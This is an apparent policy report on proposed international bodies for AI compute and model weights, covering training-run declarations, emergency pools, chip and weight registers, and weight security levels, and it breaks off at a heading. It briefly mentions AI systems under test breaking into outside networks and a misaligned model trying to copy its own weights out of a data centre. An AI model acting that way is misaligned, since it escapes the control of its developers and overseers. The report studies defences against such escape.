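# International institutions for AI compute and model weights: mandatory reporting and shared emergency capacity

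## What compute and model weights are, and what an international body could do with them

An international institution for artificial intelligence (AI) compute and model weights would be founded by states, through a treaty or a looser agreement, and would have authority over both. Compute here means the specialised chips that do the computing, and model weights are the file that holds the trained system. Every advanced AI system needs both. No such institution exists, but there are two competing designs. A reporting regime would oblige states and companies to disclose large training runs, and perhaps who holds the resulting files. An emergency pool would give member states shared experts, computing power, money and legal permissions to use when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across borders.

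### From chips to a file

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, including graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to render images, and AI researchers adopted them for training around 2010 to 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of the technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Algorithms are the instructions for processing data, and chips carry out those instructions.

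Training produces a model. Most current models are artificial neural networks, which amount to very long lists of numbers, called model weights, that a computer multiplies and adds together with its input. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is noise. The training program gives the network a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions, over a large part of the text on the internet, the network can write computer code or hold a conversation. The whole computation is called a training run, and it produces a file of weights. A later run can start from that file instead of from random numbers, as when a developer trains a finished model further on narrower data or on people's ratings of its answers.

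The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. The total depends on how many weights the model has, how much data the developer uses and how many times the run goes over the same data. Developers settle most of this before training starts, so they can estimate the total in advance.

That makes FLOP convenient for lawmakers, who can attach a duty to every training run above a certain threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A United States executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, covering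 those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast enough networking between their chips. A cluster exactly at the American threshold, running at full speed, would reach the European one in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters never run quite at full speed, so it would take longer, but still only days.

When a trained model runs, its weights stay fixed, and answering a question takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, though an operator can run a great many copies at once. Training a frontier model typically ties up thousands of chips working together in one place for a limited period, but the trained model can run anywhere with a copy of the weights and enough chips. An institution that monitors only training runs will therefore learn that a model exists, but little about who is using it or for what.

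### Why proposals start from compute

Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models because chips are physical objects, while the other three are information, which one person can copy without taking it from anyone else. Sastry and colleagues based the fullest early argument for compute governance on this difference, and Ansari, writing two years later, relies on much the same properties.

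Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a seller can withhold them from a buyer. Governments have already used this property. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again a year later. Its rules also cover chipmaking equipment, including the Dutch firm ASML's machines, which print very fine circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Belfield, a researcher whom Ansari quotes, sees these controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

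Compute can also be counted. A law can set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company can work out whether it is above or below it. No one can do the same for the cleverness of an algorithm or the quality of a dataset. According to Sastry and colleagues, a small number of firms dominate AI chip design, lithography machines and fabrication plants, and newcomers cannot quickly add capacity. An agreement that bound those firms would therefore cover most of the world's supply of new chips. But Ansari warns that the period in which such concentration makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter.

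Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold rise about every 20 months. At that pace, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. One group of researchers has recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would offset about 20 months of growth. But algorithms also improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A regulator who has only the FLOP figure cannot account for both trends. Sastry and colleagues add that narrow models can be dangerous in one field, such as a military application, while using too little compute for any sensible threshold to cover them. They still advise against regulating small-scale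 computing, because monitoring it would intrude on privacy.

Ansari finds that the European, American and British arrangements all depend on figures that developers report about themselves. Whether anyone could check those figures, for instance by tracking chips, is a separate technical question.

### Why weights are harder

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of a theft, although network logs may show signs of it. Nothing in a copy shows how many others exist. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, gives up knowing how many copies exist when it releases the weights.

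Advocates of an AI agency often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison works fairly well for chips but mostly fails for weights. An inspector can discover that uranium is missing by measuring the stock, but this method can't detect a copied file because the original stays in place.

A developer can control access to a model as long as the weights are only on machines it controls. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update recounts the episode in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The shutdown was clumsy, but it cut off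 access. If the weights had been available for download, an order to Anthropic could not have stopped people from running their own copies.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Rules about weights are therefore most effective when backed by rules about hardware, but neither kind of rule does much to control a model small enough to run on ordinary equipment.

### What a body could do

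Proposals for an international AI institution predate the recent events that have made the idea urgent. A 2023 literature review, *International AI Institutions*, counted 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and sharing benefits or access. The table lists the possible functions for compute and weights.

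| Function | What the body would do | What members would have to grant |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Agree on common tests, definitions and thresholds | Some alignment of national rules |
| Collecting reports | Receive declarations of training runs, chips, weights or incidents | Commercial and military secrets |
| Inspecting | Compare declarations with evidence from sites and hardware | Entry to data centres |
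| Rationing chips | Cap, license or allocate compute | Control over their own AI industry |
| Responding to emergencies | Send people, tools and compute against an AI system that is doing harm | Resources held ready, and leave for outsiders to act |
| Developing AI jointly | Train and own models in common | Money, chips and scientists |

The reporting regime belongs in the second row and the emergency pool in the fifth. The 2023 review gave emergency response its own category but placed reporting under scientific consensus-building, where a registry of important AI systems and a worldwide incident database were two parts of a proposed Global AI Observatory. The purpose of collecting facts, on that view, was to inform debate. A year later, Sastry and colleagues moved the idea closer to regulation by listing compulsory reporting of training compute and an international chip registry among the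 ways to give governments "visibility" of AI development. They offered these as illustrations and noted that they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable.

A practical reason to make reporting mandatory is that companies own much of the relevant data and don't otherwise have to share it. Critics in the 2023 review pointed out that this would make a scientific panel on digital technology harder to run than the climate panel it is modeled on.

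More ambitious schemes combine several rows. Belfield has proposed domestic rules tied to compute, an agency modelled on the IAEA, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an American-led partnership to build frontier AI. Another group wants a "Global Compute Pause Button", with hardware that stops working when it reaches a FLOP limit. In April 2026 Ansari judged that international proposals of this kind were still concepts or in early negotiation, and that they relied on technical mechanisms nobody had yet built to the necessary standard.

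### The two designs defined

A reporting regime is an international arrangement whose main duty is to disclose specified facts, such as training runs, stocks of chips, holdings of weights, or incidents. Suppose a company plans a run above the threshold. It estimates the total FLOP and files a formal report, called a declaration, with the international body, either directly or through its government. The body's permanent staff, the secretariat, records the declaration, compares it with what it knows of the company's chips and earlier runs, and gives members whatever information the founding agreement lets them see. The basic duty ends there. If the company had to wait for permission to start, the arrangement would be a licensing system and would belong with the rationing of chips. A reporting regime is meant to produce knowledge before any harm occurs. Incident reports come after an event,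 but their main use is to warn others who have not yet had the same failure.

An emergency pool consists of people, compute, tools, money and legal permissions that members commit in advance for joint use in an AI emergency, when harm has begun or is imminent. States can always offer help after a disaster, but in a pool the engineers are already on a roster, some chips are already reserved, and each member's law already lets a joint team examine a network or take a server offline. For example, if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) were spreading through hospital computers in several countries, a member would raise the alarm, and whoever the agreement empowers would decide whether this was an emergency. If it was, the team would trace the machines running the agent, get their owners to cut it off, and use the reserved chips for defensive software and for studying the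 model.

A reporting regime monitors compute, while an emergency pool includes it as part of its equipment. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed a different kind of pool, made up of GPUs shared within a region, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These regional pools would give countries a basic level of computing power for everyday use. They would serve as emergency pools only if members also agreed to hand over the chips in a crisis.

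### The choice before a founding conference

The founders of such a body would have a limited budget, but they would probably be constrained more by how much states would agree to. *International AI Institutions* cautions that states have lately preferred to extend existing organisations and sign non-binding agreements, and that plans for new institutions often underestimate this preference.

If a conference chose reporting, its members would have to agree to share sensitive information year after year, and in quiet times they would get little in return. The burden would fall mainly on the few states and companies with very large clusters, and if one of them stayed out, the record would be missing some of the most important data. The money would pay for analysts and secure databases, and for inspectors if members allowed them.

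If a conference chose the pool, members would disclose less in ordinary times than under mandatory reporting, but they would agree in advance to let outsiders act inside their networks in a future emergency, under conditions they cannot fully foresee. The money would pay for keeping capacity ready, including reserve chips that would sit idle and earn nothing. A few willing states could start a pool and get some protection from it immediately, which is an advantage over reporting, although their team would have no right to work on servers in countries outside the agreement.

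A secretariat with complete declarations but no response team could follow a disaster in detail without being able to stop it. A response team without declarations might arrive not knowing who trained the model, who else holds the weights or where there is enough compute to run it. One answer is a body that does both jobs, and the 2023 review raises that possibility, again with the IAEA in mind. If there is money and consent for only one at the outset, the choice depends largely on whether the delegates believe governments would act on a worrying declaration. If governments would act, reporting could prevent the emergency; otherwise, shared emergency capacity is the better choice.

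### What existed in December 2026

In early December 2026 no international body could compel reports on chips or weights, and none held an emergency pool. The UN General Assembly had set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its main functions are common technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source AI, according to the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states. In September, after AI systems under test had broken into outside networks, a group of national leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026),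 which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The nine governments and nine companies that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November said only, on this point, that they saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

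## The case for mandatory reporting of training runs

No treaty obliges anyone to declare a training run, so the case for such a duty rests on designs on paper and a few domestic laws. Two of the designs fit together well. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a national register of advanced models should contain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China under which neither country could carry out a very large run without declaring it. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the treaty as a test case for verification, not as a model to copy.

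### How a declaration would work

States would sign the treaty, but companies know how their chips are being used, so each state would need a law requiring its companies to report. Daley would have these laws cover AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters. Developers often rent chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. If the developer and the provider both have to report the same training run, the secretariat can compare their reports.

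The reporting duty would apply to training runs above a FLOP threshold. McKernon and colleagues wanted a threshold high enough to exempt every model already on the market in September 2024 and low enough to cover the next generation. They would also let a developer group its models into families and maintain full entries only for the most capable ones. A treaty would also need a rule that adds up compute across successive stages of training, because otherwise a developer could stop just short of the threshold, save the weights and call the next stage a new run.

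The two designs differ on timing. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before releasing it to the public. That suits a regulator concerned with products, but it is too late for a rival government, because a developer may use a model privately for months or never release it. Daley's treaty requires a declaration before the training run starts. The difference matters because large clusters work quickly. At a realistic speed, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

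An advance declaration can contain only estimates, so the developer would have to file again when the training run ends. The table shows what each filing would contain. The right-hand column comes mostly from McKernon and colleagues' list, and the middle column contains what a secretariat would need to interpret an advance declaration like Daley's.

| Subject | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
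| Responsibility | Developer, responsible officer, owner of the data centre | Any changes |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, sites, planned dates | Chip-hours used |
| Computation | Estimated FLOP, with the working | Final FLOP, including later training |
| Model | Planned size, and any earlier model it starts from | Number of weights, outline of the architecture, whether the weights are open |
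| Data | Planned amount | Amount, type and origin |
| Safety and security | Protection for the weights | Test results, purpose of the model, monitoring after release |

McKernon and colleagues would also make developers return to each entry twice a year to confirm or correct it.

Declarations would probably reach the secretariat through national authorities. McKernon and colleagues want each government to run its own registry, outsource little of the work, and use a format compatible with international standards. In Daley's treaty, the two countries would jointly govern the secretariat, which would receive a narrow set of tamper-evident records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat would request managed access, which is an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

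There is less agreement about who should read the declarations. McKernon and colleagues favour confidentiality, and Daley devotes much of his article to the secrets that even narrow records might leak. In one workable arrangement, the secretariat would read everything, give member governments the size, place and dates of each run, and publish only totals. Members would lose some detail but would still be warned of each run.

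Neither design requires developers to seek permission on safety grounds, although Daley's forbids large runs that nobody declares or monitors. McKernon and colleagues explicitly rule out licensing. They would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to register, and would require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is on the register. This check would deprive unregistered models of customers, but it would not affect models that developers don't want to sell.

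Registers of this kind are common in other industries. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, companies must register any chemical that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The American Select Agent Program keeps a database of organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including who has access to them, and inspectors confirm the entries. Weight is as crude a measure of a chemical's danger as a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is of a model's. REACH uses weight to decide who must register and then requires toxicological data, and a compute threshold could work in the same way.

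### Runs, chips or whole data centres

A secretariat could also collect reports about chips or data centres. A report on a single training run is the most informative for its length, because it links an amount of computation to a developer and a model. But the developer decides what counts as the run, and a secretariat with only these reports could not detect undeclared runs.

A register of chip owners, like the one Sastry and colleagues suggested, would help with that. It would list advanced AI chips with their owners and locations, and owners would report sales and moves. Manufacturers' sales records would supply much of the first list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech way to keep such a list accurate, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately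 if governments let the inspectors in.

The register could leave out phones and home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. The article also cites an estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

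Chip ownership figures show only how much computing a company could do. A company with 100,000 chips could be training a model, answering customers' questions or leaving half of them switched off. To find out, the secretariat would need reports of how much computing each data centre did in a month and roughly what kind. These reports would include work that a rule about training runs would not cover, but they would also reveal far more of a company's ordinary business.

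A chip register and run declarations complement each other, and the burden of having both is tolerable. The secretariat can use the register to work out how much computing a company could have done, then compare that with how much the company says it did.

### Estimating one run in two ways

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 49 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Active parameters are the weights a model uses on each piece of text, which in many large models is only some of them. A token is a word or part of a word.

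For each token, the model needs about two operations per active weight to produce its output, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The estimate from the model is therefore:

6 × 49 billion parameters × 40 trillion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The declaration also states that the run occupied 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. At its peak an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. The estimate from the hardware is:

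20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware could have done about three and a half times as much work as the declared model needed. The secretariat could infer very little from a 20% difference, because the utilisation figure is only a guess, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

Some explanations are harmless. The chips may have achieved about 11% of their peak performance because the run went badly. Or training may have taken only 17 days, with the rest of the time spent on failed starts, tests and serving customers. But the company may also have trained the model on 140 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, or used the same cluster to train two more models of the same size without reporting them. The secretariat would ask for the record of jobs on the cluster and, if the company rented the chips, for the cloud provider's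 bill.

The company's legal position would be the same under either estimate, since both are above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Someone checking only whether the company had to report would therefore see no problem, even though the unexplained computing is enough for two more runs above the European threshold.

The hardware also limits the total to about 10²⁶ operations, which the cluster could reach only by running at full speed for all 60 days. However, an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a declaration would have to state the number format too.

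### The laws already in force

An international regime could save effort by collecting what companies already have to tell their own governments. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers have duties, but they ask for different things.

| Law | Threshold | Main reporting duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it; keep technical documentation, including training compute, for the regulator | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
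| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on large developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state | 1 January 2027 |

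Only the European duty resembles a declaration. A developer generally knows beforehand that a run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two-week notification period can begin before training does. California and New York use FLOP to identify the developers they regulate, but do not require them to announce a run or state its size. However, the AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes, which are the ones a rival government would most want to know about.

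Reporting laws don't even share much vocabulary. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that SB 53 bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and that neither category has a direct counterpart in European law. A secretariat that merged the two sets of filings would have trouble telling whether they described the same kind of event.

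The study focuses on jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, a group in which it includes the EU. It examined twenty of these jurisdictions' rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

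So there is little law outside Europe for an international regime to build on, and with a high threshold these countries would have few training runs to report. Schwab and colleagues defined a frontier developer using California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the estimated compute of both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fell below it. But many of these countries have data centres, and Daley notes that a real agreement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. These countries would therefore contribute more to a register of chips than to a register of training runs.

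### Warning a rival

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that it would warn governments of each other's training runs without requiring them to slow down or give up anything they meant to build. Suppose two rival countries are both building more capable AI, and one hears a rumour that the other has started an enormous secret run. If it ignores the rumour, it may face a model it has no defence against, but if it believes the rumour, it may commandeer chips and cut its own safety tests short over a run that may not exist. If both countries had to declare their runs, each could prepare its defences or plan a run of its own before the other's model existed.

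Daley calls this reciprocal warning and considers it weaker than a cap on what AI systems can do, but still worth having. His treaty would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run on covered chips above a set amount of computation, and would prohibit any run of that size that was not both declared and monitored. Concealing such a run would then be a breach in itself and evidence of bad intent, whereas today a secret run could be an ordinary trade secret.

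He attaches three conditions. Both countries must expect to go on developing AI. Neither can believe that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. They must also stand to lose more from an emergency scramble to catch up than they would gain by hiding a run.

The condition about monopoly is the most doubtful. If the leading country thinks its lead will be decisive, a warning only helps the country behind, and the leader has no reason to sign. Daley accepts this and says he assumes a shared interest without proving it exists. He thinks the bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last, which is a much weaker requirement than both being sure that it would not. But a government that believed AI was about to speed up AI development might be sure that a lead would last, and it would also have the most dangerous runs to declare.

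The warning has to arrive early, because if the other side discovers a run after the developer has finished the model and copied the weights, it has no time to use the information. Daley therefore wants evidence to arrive during the run, along with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

### Plan A

A more ambitious proposal uses declarations to prepare for a halt. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, set out a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project describes the scenario's policy, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

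*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by a sympathetic reader, describes a sequence of events that starts when the United States, China and by extension other countries publicly declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably with checks that data centres are running only existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations, but companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

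The declarations have to come first because nobody can confirm a pause without knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would find them. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

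Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give a similar figure of about 99% for the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that a country could declare. They estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost several billion dollars and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did.

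The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of hardware. A country with the equivalent of ten million H100s could hide 150,000 of them, and at 40% utilisation those chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days. According to the plan, a hidden project would still be far smaller than the open ones and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues against this answer. Over time, countries accumulate chips, and companies publish algorithms that the regime then bans as too dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could apply all the banned techniques almost at once, and Forethought warns that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. If so, other governments could use an accurate chip inventory to see who had the means to do it, but they would have very little warning.

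Plan A also assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would. Plan A argues that China would agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. By Daley's reasoning, the same facts should make the leading country hesitate, and the scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that America decides wisely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote Plan A, have since suggested a more modest start. *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and then try to extend it abroad. The European notification would be a better model for that first step than anything in California or New York.

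### Objections

Critics can fairly say that mandatory reporting doesn't stop dangerous training runs, since a company that declares one and then carries it out has met its obligation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint about Plan A, which it calls half of a deal because the plan explains in great detail how to make compute visible to governments but has no procedures for deciding what to do next.

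Defenders can reply that reciprocal warning is useful even without restraint, because it helps governments prepare better and panic less. McKernon and colleagues add that registration often comes first in other fields because it identifies who is responsible. A company that registers must name an agent to receive legal papers, which makes it possible to sue the company. Governments would still have to act on what they learned, and the kind of agency Belfield proposes would need powers that a reporting regime lacks.

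Any fixed FLOP threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make rules about giant clusters useless. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but didn't show where the figure came from.

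The members of a regime could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule and use the test results in each declaration to see whether smaller runs were producing stronger models. This would work for gradual improvement but would fail if a dangerous model could be trained on a university department's equipment. Astral Codex Ten concedes that verifiable deals would then become impossible. The article puts that point decades away, but that forecast could easily be wrong.

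Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because it uses computation that the formula that multiplies by six doesn't count. The model produces many answers, a program or a person scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing an answer takes about two operations per active weight for each token, even if the developer never trains on that answer. If the company in the worked example generated 100 trillion tokens this way, it would use about another 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as the declared run. The solution is mostly to draft the rule so that the declaration must count every operation that contributes to the model, including those used to produce answers that the developer throws away.

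A rule about training runs, however it is drafted, would not record computing that takes place after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, so a developer can give it new abilities without a new training run. The 20,000 chips in the example could, at the same utilisation, produce about 420 trillion tokens in 60 days, ten times as much text as the model trained on, though real systems would produce fewer. Daley accepts the point and defends training compute only as a near-term indicator, which governments would have to revise as the technology changed.

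Some of the work on those chips may also be AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for governments and the public to see more of how AI companies automate their own research. A count of training runs would not show this. Regular reports of total data-centre use would at least show when a company moves chips from serving customers to internal work. Companies would resist these reports more than declarations of training runs, so a founding conference would do better to start with runs and chip ownership, and to set a date in the agreement for reviewing that choice.

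## Reporting who holds model weights

When a declared training run ends, the developer has a file of weights, and other governments may want to know where copies of it go. A register of weights would require everyone who holds a copy to report it. It would be harder to run than a register of training runs, because nothing can show that every copy has been reported.

A secretariat can check a company's declared training runs against the total computing its chips could have done. It has no similar total for copies of model weights, so it cannot tell from the register alone whether any holders are missing.

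Model weights can be copied quickly. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on one storage drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer the whole file in 14 minutes.

Even an honest company couldn't usefully list every copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 14 of them to hold this model, and each group needs its own copy. A company using 100,000 H100s to serve customers could have about 7,000 copies running, and the number would change through the day. A workable register would therefore list sites and the people responsible for them, without counting the copies at each site.

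### What a holder could declare

McKernon and colleagues propose a registry with an entry for each model, not for each holder of its weights. A register of holders would also need a way to identify the weights file.

A company can identify the model weights it holds, without revealing them, by reporting a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. But anyone who has seen the string can repeat it, so an inspector who wanted proof of possession would have to watch the holder calculate it from the file.

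| Declared item | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The file under inspection is identical to the registered one | Whether other copies exist, including altered ones, which have different fingerprints |
| Sites and legal custodians | Who must answer for the known copies, and where inspectors can go | Copies at sites that nobody listed |
| Security level | What protection the holder claims to have | Whether it would stop a determined attacker |
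| People and companies with access | Whom to question after a leak | What they did with their access |
| Transfers | Who sent the file to whom, if both parties report it | Transfers that neither party reports |
| Deletion | One copy has gone, if an inspector watched | Backups and copies elsewhere |
| Theft or suspected theft | Someone unknown may have the model | Thefts that the holder missed, and where the file is now |

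Fingerprints are most useful for linking a model to its test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, could confirm that a company is running the weights that evaluators tested. It adds that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Routine further training would change the fingerprint, so developers would have to register each version they deploy.

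The theft report is probably the most valuable, because it lets other governments prepare for an unknown party having the model. Companies will be reluctant to file one, since a theft is embarrassing and they will often be unsure that one has happened. They should therefore have to report suspected thefts as well as proven ones, and the secretariat should keep early reports confidential.

A full register would also help thieves choose which sites to attack and which employees to approach. National authorities could reduce this danger by keeping the names and addresses themselves and sending the secretariat only fingerprints, security levels, the number of custodians and any reports of theft.

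### How secure is secure enough

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system could probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the operations those agencies treat as top priorities. The report also identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

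A scale defined by the attackers a company can withstand is awkward to use in a register, because a company cannot observe its own level until someone attacks it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into requirements that engineers can build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as version 0.1 in March 2026 and is designed against an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

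The draft mainly covers measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and secure chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The task force thanks security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

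A company that declared security level 5 (SL5) in 2026 would be reporting its own assessment of its security. Lower levels are easier to assess, and companies have yet to make some basic improvements. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expects them to start keeping weights only in data centres.

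RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the techniques that improve AI systems, listing 44 kinds of attack and proposing five further security levels. An employee can give away some of these techniques in a short conversation, without copying a file as stealing weights would require. A rival who learned the techniques and had enough chips could train a similar model from scratch. That model's fingerprint would not match any in the register, so only a register of training runs might reveal it.

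### Keeping weights inside a data centre

A secretariat could be more confident that no other copies existed if the weights had always been stored where they could not be copied out. The SL5 draft would keep them in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building that run only approved software. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no outside connection. Two people have to authorise critical operations, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails.

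The limit works because weights are much larger than text. If an enclave could send out at most one megabit a second, the 1.05-terabyte file would take about 97 days to leave instead of 14 minutes, which would give the operator far longer to notice the transfer. A token of text is about four bytes, so the same line could still carry some 30,000 tokens of answers every second.

That may be enough for a company's own researchers, the main users the draft addresses, but a popular public service needs far more. At ten million tokens a second, the line would have to carry 320 megabits a second, and someone could copy the file out in about seven hours. Such a limit will therefore protect a developer that sells access to its model less than one that uses its model only internally.

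The limit also makes it harder to train a model across several sites, as developers increasingly want to do, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to carry anything above the limit on encrypted drives, and they concede that this may make such training infeasible. They also find that commercial AI chips don't meet their requirements, and warn that the missing security features take years to develop.

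*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, as one way to track every running copy of a model, using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors could use this approach to check a declaration. The monitoring would have to begin during training, because securing the weights later would not show whether they had already been copied elsewhere. Even then, the secretariat would have good reason to believe that no other copy existed but could not prove it.

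The SL5 draft also mentions that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from its developer's, might try to copy its own weights out of the building. Many of the same defences would apply, but this version contains no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

### Export controls on weights

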